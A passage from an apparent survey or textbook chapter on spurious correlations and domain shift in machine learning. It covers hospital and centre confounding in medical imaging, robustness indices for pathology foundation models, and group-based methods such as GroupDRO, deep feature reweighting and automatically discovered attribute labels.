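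Results are similar on WILDS, a collection of shifts taken from real applications. One of its tasks is to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews by people who wrote none of the training reviews. Of the five leaderboard entries that Zhu and colleagues list, pooled ERM has the highest average accuracy, at 72.0%. IRM has 70.3%, CORAL (which aligns feature statistics across domains) 71.1% and GroupDRO (which gives more weight to groups with high loss) 70.0%. For the reviewer at the tenth percentile of accuracy, only LISA does better than ERM, with 54.7% against 54.2%, and the difference is within the margin of error.

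Zhu and colleagues attribute such results to a property of the benchmarks. In most image collections, the same classifier is the best possible in every domain, because the correct label for a picture of a dog is "dog" whether it is a photograph or a sketch. Telling the model which domain an image comes from therefore cannot lower the minimum error. This is not true under *posterior drift*, where the correct label for the same input differs between domains.

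To measure what domain information is worth, they compare two error rates. R_pool is the lowest error that any classifier can reach from the input x alone, and R_DI is the lowest it can reach from x together with metadata m that describe the domain. The margin γ(x, m) is the probability of the most likely label minus that of the second most likely, given x and m. Then

E[γ(x, m) · 1(the two best classifiers disagree)] ≤ R_pool − R_DI ≤ P(the two best classifiers disagree).

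Metadata are therefore valuable when they often change the best answer and the new answer is confident. If the margin is always at least γ, and two random draws of metadata for the same input give different best answers with probability at least ε, then the gain is at least γε/2.

For example, suppose two equally common groups of annotators read a certain kind of sentence in opposite ways, one as positive and the other as negative, and each group gives its usual label 90% of the time. A classifier is wrong 50% of the time without the annotator's group as an input and 10% of the time with it, a gain of 40 points. Here γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.5, and the formula guarantees a gain of at least 20 points.

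Zhu and colleagues tested the theory in three settings by adding the metadata to the model's input:

| Task | Metadata | Pooled ERM | ERM with metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment labels from annotators who often disagree | Annotator's demographic profile | 49.1% | 90.5% |
| Amazon star ratings | 20 other reviews by the same person | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Objects in four visual styles, small CLIP model | Short description of the style | 95.0% | 95.4% |
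| The same, large CLIP model | Short description of the style | 98.6% | 98.6% |

The order fits the theory, but the first gain is surprisingly large for a demographic profile. Another method that used metadata reached only 54.2% on that task, so the result needs an independent check.

A developer can apply the theory by asking whether two domains would ever give the same input different labels. To some extent this happens with X-rays, since an ambiguous shadow is more likely to be pneumonia in a hospital where pneumonia is common. But the theory concerns average error over domains drawn from the same population as the training domains, so it gives no guarantee for the worst domain. A model that receives the hospital's name as an input can also use the name as a shortcut.

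### When an added hospital makes the model worse

When developers pool images from hospitals with different disease rates, the look of a hospital's images helps predict the disease, as Zech and colleagues showed in their pneumonia study.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, measured how often adding training data from a second hospital does harm. They used four public collections of chest X-rays (MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest) and treated each as one hospital. For each of nine labels, such as pneumonia or "no finding", they trained one network on a single hospital and another on that hospital plus a second. They tested both networks on new scans from both hospitals, divided into four groups by hospital and by whether the label applied. The 12 ordered pairs of hospitals and nine labels give 108 comparisons. In 47 of them (43%), adding the second hospital lowered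 worst-group accuracy, even though the test included scans from that hospital.

Edema, or fluid in the lungs, shows how strong the new correlation can be. It appears in 26% of CheXpert's 192,000 scans and in 1.2% of PadChest's 100,000. If a developer pools the two datasets, about 98% of the scans with edema come from CheXpert, compared with 59% of the scans without it.

A network that uses the hospital as a shortcut should improve on scans where the shortcut gives the right answer (here CheXpert scans with edema and PadChest scans without it) and get worse on the rest. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 harmful cases. They also found that part of the benefit of adding a second hospital comes from having more scans. When they cut the two-hospital training set to the size of the single-hospital one, the share of comparisons in which the second hospital hurt performance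 rose from 43% to 51%.

For most diseases, adding a hospital did more harm when its disease rate was much lower than the original hospital's. A second hospital almost always helped with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but seldom with pneumonia, which was harder to predict. Median worst-group accuracy was only 36% for cardiomegaly and 16% for pneumonia. With accuracies this low, the decision threshold probably matters too. Adding a hospital with few cases makes a network less likely to predict the disease at any hospital, so it may miss more cases even without identifying which hospital an image came from.

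One fix is to discard healthy scans from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two hospitals' rates match. This raised worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 harmful cases, but the balanced pair beat the single hospital in only 33. Of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital had helped, balancing hurt in 26, probably because it discards data. In the edema example, it would keep about 4,700 of PadChest's 100,000 scans. Weighting the scans differently would keep them all, but Compton and colleagues did not test this.

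A second weakness of balancing is that it removes only the overall link between hospital and disease. The two may still be related among scans that look alike, and a network can exploit that relationship. Developers should therefore train a model on each large source alone as well as on the pool, and compare the results for each group.

### Finding domain signals before and after training

A hospital's signature is dangerous when it predicts the label and a network can detect it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration call these two conditions utility and detectability, and built G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced Bias Testing) around them. The tool examines a dataset's metadata before anyone trains a model on it. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August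 2026), G-AUDIT rated image height, image width and year of collection the greatest risks in a set of medical images. In a set of health records used to study stigmatising language, it rated clinical specialty a greater risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks.

Few people would have listed image height as a possible spurious feature, so an audit of this kind can increase coverage with little effort. However, it covers only the attributes that someone recorded. For example, photographs of skin lesions from cancer clinics often include a ruler, which the audit will miss unless someone has noted its presence.

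After training, a *probe* shows whether the network's features encode the domain. The developer freezes the network, records the activations of its second-to-last layer and trains a simple classifier to predict the domain from them. Compton and colleagues trained separate probes on scans with and without the disease, so that the probes could not use the diagnosis to guess the hospital. In every network they examined, whatever its disease and training hospitals, the features separated the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals the network had never seen. The same features gave only 70–80% accuracy on the disease.

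They also trained networks to recognise the hospital from small squares cut from the centre of each scan. With 8 × 8 pixels, the networks distinguished all four hospitals with 73% accuracy, against 25% for guessing. They separated MIMIC and CheXpert from NIH and PadChest with 99.6% accuracy. Cropping out the markers at the edges would not remove this signal.

A successful probe shows that domain information is present, but doesn't show that a diagnosis depends on it. Compton and colleagues cite earlier work in which even a network with random weights grouped scans by scanner type. It is more useful to compare the strength of the domain signal with that of the core features.

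### The robustness index and its different scales

Pathologists have made the most detailed comparisons of this kind. A pathology foundation model is a large network pretrained on microscope images of tissue, often millions, usually without labels. It converts each small patch of an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which developers use to train diagnostic models. Laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan tissue, and the embeddings record these differences along with the biology.

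de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the *robustness index* to weigh one against the other. For each patch, they take the k patches with the most similar embeddings. They count how many of these neighbours share the patch's cancer type and how many share its medical centre, add up each count over all patches, and divide:

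R = (neighbours of the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same medical centre).

An R above 1 means that cancer type shapes the neighbourhoods more than the medical centre does. De Jong and colleagues used k = 50 and 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five centres. They describe infinity as the ideal value, but R would be only about 4 in this dataset if the embeddings grouped the patches perfectly by cancer type and ignored the centre, because about a quarter of the neighbours would still share the centre by chance.

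Of the ten models De Jong and colleagues tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h both scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. They then examined patches that a nearest-neighbour classifier had assigned to the wrong cancer type. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the patch's own centre, compared with the fifth of misleading neighbours expected if centres played no part.

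The ratio has a weakness, because a neighbour that shares both the cancer type and the centre raises both counts and reveals nothing about which signal is stronger. PathoROB, a larger benchmark published in June 2026, leaves such neighbours out. Its index is

RI = SO / (SO + OS),

where SO is the number of neighbours with the same biological class from another centre, and OS is the number of neighbours of another class from the same centre. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and biology dominates above 0.5. Suppose a patch has ten neighbours, of which six share both its class and its centre, three share only the class and one shares only the centre. The ratio index is 9/7, or about 1.29, while the PathoROB index is 3/4, or 0.75. Without the underlying counts, nobody can convert one into the other.

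PathoROB covers 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped build it, reports that the hospital could be predicted from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a model classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) cites robustness scores ranging from 0.463 to 0.877, on a 0–1 scale, from an earlier account of the same evaluation.

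The PathoROB index can depend on a small part of the data. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, examined it on Camelyon, a set of lymph-node patches with and without breast cancer metastases. The index is calculated there from each patch's 11 nearest neighbours, but most of these share both the patch's class and its centre, so they don't count. Only 10–46% of patches, depending on the model, had any neighbour that counted, so the models were compared on different patches.

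Their alternative, the cross-confounder robustness margin (CRoMa), searches outward from each patch until it has five neighbours of each informative kind. With d_SO and d_OS as the average distances to them, the patch scores

(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

A positive score means that a patch is closer to patches of the same class from other centres than to patches of another class from its own centre. On Camelyon, the 20 models' median scores ranged from −0.44 to 0.20. Even for Virchow2, which tied for the highest median, 12.9% of patches scored zero or less.

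| Measure | Scale | Biology dominates | Neighbours examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio index, de Jong and colleagues | 0 upwards | Above 1 | 50 nearest |
| PathoROB index, as Grisi and colleagues ran it | 0 to 1 | Above 0.5 | 11, 61 or 71 nearest, depending on the dataset |
| CRoMa, Grisi and colleagues | −1 to 1 | Above 0 | 5 nearest of each informative kind |

The number of neighbours varies even between papers that use the same version of the index. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) uses the ratio index with 25 neighbours instead of 50.

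Grisi and colleagues also checked whether their margin predicts shortcut learning. They trained simple classifiers on each model's embeddings while increasing the correlation between centre and diagnosis in the training data. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 for centres in the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 for unseen centres. An ordinary nearest-neighbour probe that predicts the centre ranked the models almost identically on Camelyon (its rank correlation with the median margin was −0.94). A developer who only wants to rank pretrained models can therefore use the probe, but the margin is more useful for finding individual patches where the centre dominates.

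All these measures need a label for the confounder. Using a centre label avoids having to name the cues, because it covers everything that differs between centres, including the stain and the scanner. However, it misses cues that vary within a centre.

Ebbert and Della Corte's benchmark shows how strong slide-specific signals can be. It contains nine prostate biopsy slides, each from a different patient at the same institution. Seven foundation models identified the slide that a patch came from with 81–90% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Classifiers of tissue patterns were 20 to 27 percentage points more accurate on patches from slides they had trained on than on patches from a new slide. HistoEncoder had the strongest slide signal but was also the most accurate on new slides, at 59.7%, so a strong domain signal does not rule out strong core features. Nine slides are too few to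 rank models with confidence, but they are enough to show that removing differences between centres would leave other shortcuts in place.

### From image patches to diagnoses

Pathologists diagnose whole slides, each of which supplies many patches. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, found that the centre signal reaches slide-level predictions, even though combining the patches could have diluted it. They tested six foundation models on skin, breast and lung cancer, using four datasets with two centres each and two methods of combining patches.

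Carretero and colleagues controlled the shortcut with Cramér's V, which measures association and is 0 when centre and class are unrelated and 1 when each class comes from a single centre. With equal numbers of slides in each class and centre, a V of 0.5 means that one centre supplies 75% of the malignant slides and 25% of the benign ones. They raised V from 0 to 1 in the training data, kept the number of slides constant, and always tested on slides where centre and class were unrelated. Accuracy fell as V rose, and the drop was substantial in most configurations. CONCH and KEEP, two models pretrained on images with text, held up well on one of the breast cancer datasets even at high V.

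The summary score is the average balanced accuracy over the whole range of V. CONCH scored highest, at 85.0 out of 100 with the better method of combining patches, and Kaiko scored lowest, at 65.3 with the weaker method. The score depends on both skill and robustness, so a low value alone does not show that a model relied on the centre.

Carretero and colleagues also tried to remove the centre signal with ComBat, a method from genetics that estimates how each centre shifts and stretches every feature and then reverses it. The score fell in 34 of 48 configurations, and the average change over all 48 was a drop of 0.63 points. ComBat helped in 9 of 12 configurations on the Camelyon16 lymph-node slides but hurt in 11 of 12 on the other breast cancer dataset. One likely reason is that centre and class become almost indistinguishable at high V, so subtracting a centre's average also removes part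 of the disease signal.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, is more encouraging. It varied the stain and the scanner in controlled experiments and found that several foundation models still performed well, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different stains. The two findings are compatible, because a model can perform well on an unfamiliar stain and still use the stain as a shortcut when the stain predicts the diagnosis in the training data.

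### Fine-tuning the centre signal away

In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) changed the foundation models instead of correcting their output. They fine-tuned ten models, without diagnostic labels, to make the embeddings less sensitive to scanner and stain. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87 on the 0–1 scale.

| Model | Index before | Index after | On Camelyon alone |
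|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.48 to 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.38 to 0.87 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.02 to 0.70 |
| Phikon | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.01 to 0.24 |

The fine-tuning data included none of the five Camelyon centres, so the improvement carried over to new laboratories. Phikon-v2's embeddings clustered mainly by medical centre before fine-tuning and by the presence of cancer afterwards. The models did not appear to lose useful information. On a benchmark of 63 slide-level tasks, the average score rose for each of the ten models, and the mean across models rose from 54.9 to 56.6. On two other benchmarks, a few models stayed level or got slightly worse.

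Filiot and colleagues also conclude that a correction at the output, such as ComBat, can reduce the scanner's effect but cannot remove it entirely, even though a change of scanner looks like a simple shift that subtraction could undo when the embeddings are plotted. Their evidence comes from tissue samples scanned on five scanners. They tested whether an embedding from one scanner could retrieve the same piece of tissue from another. In the original H-Optimus-0 model, retrieval became good only in the last few layers. After fine-tuning, it became good about eight layers earlier and ended at a higher level.

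The index remains a proxy because, as Filiot and colleagues acknowledge, it does not directly measure how well a model performs a specific diagnostic task under a shift. They also did not repeat Carretero's experiment, in which the training data link the centre to the diagnosis. A score also becomes weaker evidence once developers optimise for it. *Atlas 2* (2026) reports that its models are the most robust and offer the best balance of robustness and performance, but Aignostics, the company behind them, also helped to create PathoROB.

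### What larger pretraining buys

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that foundation models help with *diversity shift* but do not handle *correlation shift* well. Diversity shift is a change in the style of the images but not their content, while correlation shift is a change in how a spurious feature relates to the label.

The visual-style task of Zhu and colleagues is a case of diversity shift. They trained a simple classifier on frozen features from three of four styles, such as photographs and cartoons, and tested it on the fourth. Features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, gave 95.0% accuracy with the small version and 98.6% with the large one. The corresponding figures for DINOv2, pretrained on images alone, were 87.6% and 96.1%. A specialised method has little room to improve on these results.

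The coloured digits described earlier are a case of correlation shift, because colour predicts the label better than shape in training but is usually wrong at test time. Even if a pretrained network represents both features perfectly, the classifier trained on top of it still gets a lower training loss by using colour, so better representations do not make it rely on shape instead.

Li and colleagues address this with a form of balancing that needs domain labels but no list of spurious features. They first train a network to predict an image's domain from the image and its class, so that its representation captures features whose relation to the class changes between domains. They then match each training image with one that has a similar representation but a different class, such as a cow on grass with a camel on grass, and run ERM on the matched data. They match the validation images in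 the same way, because selecting models on unmatched images would favour those that use the shortcut. The method reached 69.7% on the coloured digits, where label noise limits a perfect shape classifier to 75%. Like other methods that compare domains, it misses spurious cues whose relation to the class is the same in every domain.

In pathology, models pretrained on more data tend to be more robust. Ebbert and Della Corte cite a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and the PathoROB score. Virchow2, pretrained on 3.1 million slides, scored higher on the ratio index than Virchow, pretrained on 1.5 million. But Phikon-v2 scored lower than Phikon, 0.74 against 0.84, despite learning from over ten times as many image patches.

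The kind of data may matter as much as the amount. Models pretrained on images with text were among the most robust in both PathoROB and the study by Carretero and colleagues. Captions and reports usually describe the tissue rather than the scanner, so training on them may help a model learn the biology. But these models also differ from the others in size and training data, which could also explain their robustness.

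Specialised pretraining can strengthen the domain signal. Grisi and colleagues included a version of DINOv2 trained on everyday photographs as a control. Its median margin on Camelyon was 0.05, higher than that of 11 of the 20 pathology models, although it was the least accurate at distinguishing tumour from normal tissue. A model trained on unlabelled slides can learn any pattern that recurs in them, including a laboratory's stain, which appears in every slide the laboratory produces.

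## Using attribute labels made by hand or by machine

If a baseline fails on examples where a known spurious attribute suggests the wrong answer, the most direct remedy is to label that attribute and use the resulting groups in training. GroupDRO, group balancing and deep feature reweighting all do this. They can greatly improve accuracy for the labelled attributes but offer little protection against unlabelled ones, and suppressing one shortcut can increase a model's reliance on another.

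### Training on the worst group

ERM minimises the average loss, so a group with few examples has little influence on the model. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimise the loss of whichever group the model handles worst. This is group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO:

minimise over θ: max_g E_g[ℓ(θ; (x, y))],

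where θ stands for the model's parameters and E_g is the average over the training examples in group g. Switching abruptly to the worst group at every step makes training unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and adjusts it gradually:

1. Pick a group g at random, then an example (x, y) from that group.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ(θ; (x, y))) and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
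3. Update the model by θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ(θ; (x, y)).

The constants η_q and η_θ set the step sizes. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, the rare one has a loss of 2.0, the common one has a loss of 0.1, and η_q is 0.1. If the losses stayed the same, ten visits to each group would raise the rare group's weight from 0.5 to 0.87.

GroupDRO has little effect once a network fits every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on CelebA to this point, GroupDRO and ERM both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. They prevented the perfect fit by stopping early or by penalising large weights much more strongly than usual. With a penalty 1,000 times the default, GroupDRO reached 86.7% on CelebA, while ERM fell to 37.8% because a network that cannot fit every example fits the rare group poorly under ERM.

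Small groups also show a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. The smallest group in Waterbirds, water birds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, although average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

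### Balancing the groups or retraining one layer

Group balancing is simpler. A developer either discards examples until all groups are as small as the smallest (subsampling) or gives examples from rare groups more weight (reweighting). Subsampling Waterbirds would leave 4 × 56 = 224 images. Sagawa and colleagues compared reweighting with GroupDRO, tuning both the same way. One of their datasets was MultiNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its spurious feature is the presence of negation words such as "never", which are common in contradictions.

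| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Reweighting | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Reweighting captured most of the gain on the image datasets but failed on MultiNLI, apparently because it emphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, however, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that balancing matched the best methods of the time, trained faster and added no settings to tune. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing between models than for training them.

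Deep feature reweighting (DFR) needs fewer labels. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, assumes that an ordinarily trained network already detects the core features but gives them too little weight in its last layer. The developer trains the network by ERM, freezes everything except the last layer, and refits that layer as a logistic regression on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. These examples should be new to the network, because if it already classifies them all correctly, there is almost no loss left to reduce.

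DFR cannot recover a core feature that the network has discarded before its last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore retrain the classifier on features selected from all layers, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

| Method | Labels for training | Labels for validation |
|---|---|---|
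| GroupDRO | Every training example | Yes, to tune the penalty and stopping point |
| Group balancing | Every example that the developer may keep or reweight | Yes, to choose between models |
| DFR | None for the first stage, then a small balanced set | Yes, if the retraining has settings to tune |

EVaLS, which the section on training with no attribute information covers, also retrains the last layer but does without these labels.

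### What an incomplete list leaves behind

Most tests of these methods use datasets with one spurious feature, so they can't show the effect of leaving others off the list. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell urban cars such as sedans from country cars such as trucks. In training, the background matches the class in 95% of images (an alley for a sedan, a forest road for a truck), and the object also matches the class in 95% (a fire hydrant for a sedan, a cow for a truck). The two cues are independent within each class.

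According to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), the training set has 4,000 images per class. Suppose a developer labels only the background and balances on it by subsampling. Each class has 200 images with the uncommon background, so the balanced set has four groups of 200. The background no longer predicts the class in this set, but the object still matches the class in 95% of images. A model that uses only the object would have an excellent worst-group accuracy of 95% across the four labelled groups, but would be wrong on every image with an uncommon object.

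Labelling the object as well fixes this, but each of the smallest groups then has only ten images, so a fully balanced set can include only 80 of the 8,000. With a third independent cue of the same strength, the smallest group in each class would have an expected size of half an image.

Li and colleagues measure each shortcut separately. They calculate how much accuracy changes from its average under the training frequencies when only the background is uncommon, when only the object is uncommon, and when both are. The object-only model above would have a background gap of +5 points and an object gap of −95. Worst-group accuracy over all eight groups would show that the model fails but not which shortcut caused the failure, because the worst group is usually one where both cues are uncommon.

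Li and colleagues tested standard augmentation, edits aimed at a particular shortcut, methods that use attribute labels (including GroupDRO, subsampling and DFR) and methods that infer the labels. Many of these reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased reliance on another, a pattern they compare to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole.

For ImageNet, which has no attribute labels, they used separate test sets for different shortcuts. One swaps backgrounds, two change textures and styles, and ImageNet-W, which they created, puts a watermark on every validation image. They had noticed that many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, a cue that researchers had not listed despite studying ImageNet for years. Adding the watermark lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy over all classes from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across the models they tested was 10.7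 points.

Style transfer, which repaints training images so that texture stops predicting the class, widened one of the watermark gaps. Adding the watermark to pictures of cartons raised accuracy on them by 40 points for the standard network and by 52 points for the network trained on repainted images. The 12-point difference is weak evidence, since it amounts to only six of ImageNet's 50 validation images for the class. Across all classes, however, the watermark raised the predicted probability of "carton" by 7.6 points in the standard network and only 4.9 points in the network trained on repainted images.

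*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, notes that the usual tests check only known shortcuts, so they can miss a switch to an unknown one. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) proposes a theory of when such switches happen, which the next section covers. The switch does not always happen. In supplementary experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, GroupDRO kept worst-group accuracy high even when the groups were imperfectly specified.

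### Changes inside a labelled group

Even a complete set of groups protects only against changes in the groups' proportions. GroupDRO assumes that each group's training examples represent that group at test time, which is doubtful when the group has few examples. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) tested this assumption in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* by changing the rarest group in CelebA, blond men. The blond men in the training set did not wear glasses, while those in the test set did.

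| Worst-group accuracy on CelebA | Original | Glasses added at test |
|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| DFR, retrained on training data | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| Hierarchical method | 90.4% | 72.1% |

GroupDRO's average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%, because blond men make up only about 1% of the data. Glasses are in effect an unlisted attribute. No blond man in the training data wore them, so the network may have learned to treat glasses on a man as a sign of dark hair.

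An ambiguity set is the collection of test distributions against which a method tries to protect. GroupDRO's set contains every mixture of the training groups. Jo and colleagues add a second level by letting each group's distribution move a limited distance, which they measure in the network's second-to-last layer. Let z(x) be the representation of x in that layer and h the final layer. They minimise

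max_q Σ_g q_g E_g[ max ℓ(h(z′), y) over all z′ with ‖z′ − z(x)‖ ≤ ε_g ], with ε_g = ε/√n_g.

At each step, the algorithm shifts an example's representation in the direction that raises the loss, by a distance of up to ε_g. It then updates the group weights and the model as GroupDRO does, but uses the loss at the shifted point. Smaller groups have a larger ε_g, with the value for a group of 100 examples being ten times that for a group of 10,000.

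The benefit of the hierarchical method depends on what changes between training and test. When the rare group of Waterbirds contained only waterfowl in training and only seabirds at test, GroupDRO still scored 91.7%, and the hierarchical method scored 93.7%. Nobody has to specify in advance that glasses or species will change, but the method protects only against changes that are small in the network's own representation. On the glasses test, it was still 18 points below its original score.

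### Writing the labels as rules

Labelling by hand is slow, and people label only what they have thought of. *UNMASK* searches text statistically for cues, as described in the first section, and turns the cues it finds into attribute labels. Ravuru and Srivastava built it in three stages.

A language model reads training texts without their labels, proposes surface patterns that the task does not require, and writes each one as a short program. A pattern is kept only if it passes the statistical test on two separate parts of the data.

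**Causal verification.** A pattern can predict the label without the classifier using it. Ravuru and Srivastava first take texts that contain the pattern but don't have the label it usually predicts, and check whether the classifier still favours that label. One language model then edits the texts to remove the pattern, a program confirms the removal, and a second language model checks that the correct label is unchanged. They conclude that the classifier uses the pattern if its probability for the associated label falls significantly and by more than a set minimum.

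Running the verified programs on the training set gives each text an attribute label for each pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava subsample to balance the groups for each pattern separately, pool the results, and apply DFR. This avoids the very large number of groups that combining the patterns would create, but it does not balance the patterns jointly.

The verification stage separates patterns that are only in the data from shortcuts the model has learned. On MultiNLI, discovery selected ten patterns. The language model BERT used nine of them, and its successor RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the pattern with "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, even though its odds ratio was 10. On two sets of film reviews labelled by sentiment, verification rejected all 13 patterns it could test. These were mostly sentiment words, which are core features of that task,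 so a purely statistical filter would have wrongly treated them as spurious.

CivilComments is a collection of online comments in which toxicity correlates with mentions of demographic identities. Its worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels.

| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.0% | 55.7% |
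| DFR with labels from *UNMASK* | 71.8% | 72.1% |

DFR with hand-made labels had reached 70.1% in Kirichenko's work, so the automatic labels were about as good. The ten discovered patterns covered six of the eight identities but missed "male" and "female". They also included derogatory language, interjections and the frequency of "you", which are not among the official identity labels. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

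The mitigation method still has to suit the task. Retraining only the last layer did not make BERT more robust on the sentence-pair task, where the shortcuts involve the structure of whole sentences. Training the main model alongside a deliberately biased one raised accuracy by 12.6 points on HANS, a test set designed so that word-overlap shortcuts fail.

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method can find only what they can express as an exact rule, which excludes topic, style and other diffuse properties. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. An edit may also change more than the intended pattern.

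For images, *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) replaces rules with a bank of named concepts, such as "bed" or "wrinkle", and pictures of each. It groups the training images by their features and searches for concepts whose influence on the classifier varies between the groups. It then mixes pictures of a suspect concept into images from other classes, for example adding beds to photographs of dogs if beds had predicted cats. The search cannot find a concept missing from the bank, or identify beds as spurious if every training cat is on one.

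### Labels from clustered heat maps

Another way to label images is to look at how a trained network uses them. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) produces a heat map of the evidence behind each prediction and clusters similar maps. A person inspects the clusters and decides which reflect a shortcut. Delzer and Bender tested labels from this procedure in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026).

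They used five image tasks, each with one designated spurious feature:

| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smile | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Hair colour | Sex |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in lymph-node tissue | Colour cast of the hospital's images |
| Follicles | Cell layers around an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

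For each of the first four, they created one version in which the spurious feature was tied to both classes and another in which it was tied to one, which made nine cases with Follicles. Every case except Follicles had only 800 training and 200 validation images, with eight training and two validation examples in each rare group.

They tested five corrections, each starting from the same biased network: DFR, GroupDRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's activations that represents the spurious feature and removes it. RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to that direction. CFKD generates altered images that change the network's prediction, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed as well. If it has not, the image joins the training data with its original label.

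The table averages their results over the cases, and the score is the mean accuracy over the four groups. SpRAy produced usable labels in only five cases.

| Method | Nine cases, true labels | Five cases, true labels | Same five, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| GroupDRO | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
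| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD (no group labels) | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

CFKD came first in six of the nine cases, but it had another kind of help, a teacher network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert. The teacher judged four altered images for every original, so an expert would have to make 4,000 judgements for a set of 1,000 images. DFR was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender retrained its last layer on images the network had already seen, usually only 32 of them. On Follicles, with 372 images, DFR improved the score from 72.5% to 82.7%.

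SpRAy's labels were almost perfect for Squares and much worse elsewhere. In one version of CelebA Smiling, it assigned 30 images to a rare group, and only 20% of them had the right attribute label. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand. For CelebA Blond, they found no usable clusters by sex, but the images often clustered by background colour. In Camelyon17, SpRAy singled out a black bar that appeared in a few images of one class. The background colour and the black bar may be real shortcuts that nobody had listed, but the researchers could not check this without labels for them.

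Model selection was the larger problem. With two validation examples per group, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right half the time in each of two rare groups has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four validation examples correctly. Among 100 such models, about six would look perfect if their errors were independent. A model that is right 90% of the time would misclassify at least one of the four examples in about a third of cases.

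Performance fell most for methods with many settings. On CelebA Smiling with SpRAy labels, the RR-ClArC model with the best validation score reached 57.0% on the test data, compared with 68.7% using true labels. Yet the model ranked twelfth on validation did about as well as the best model trained with true labels. The noisy labels were good enough for training but not for choosing the model, which fits the finding of Idrissi and colleagues.

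### When a partial list is worth paying for

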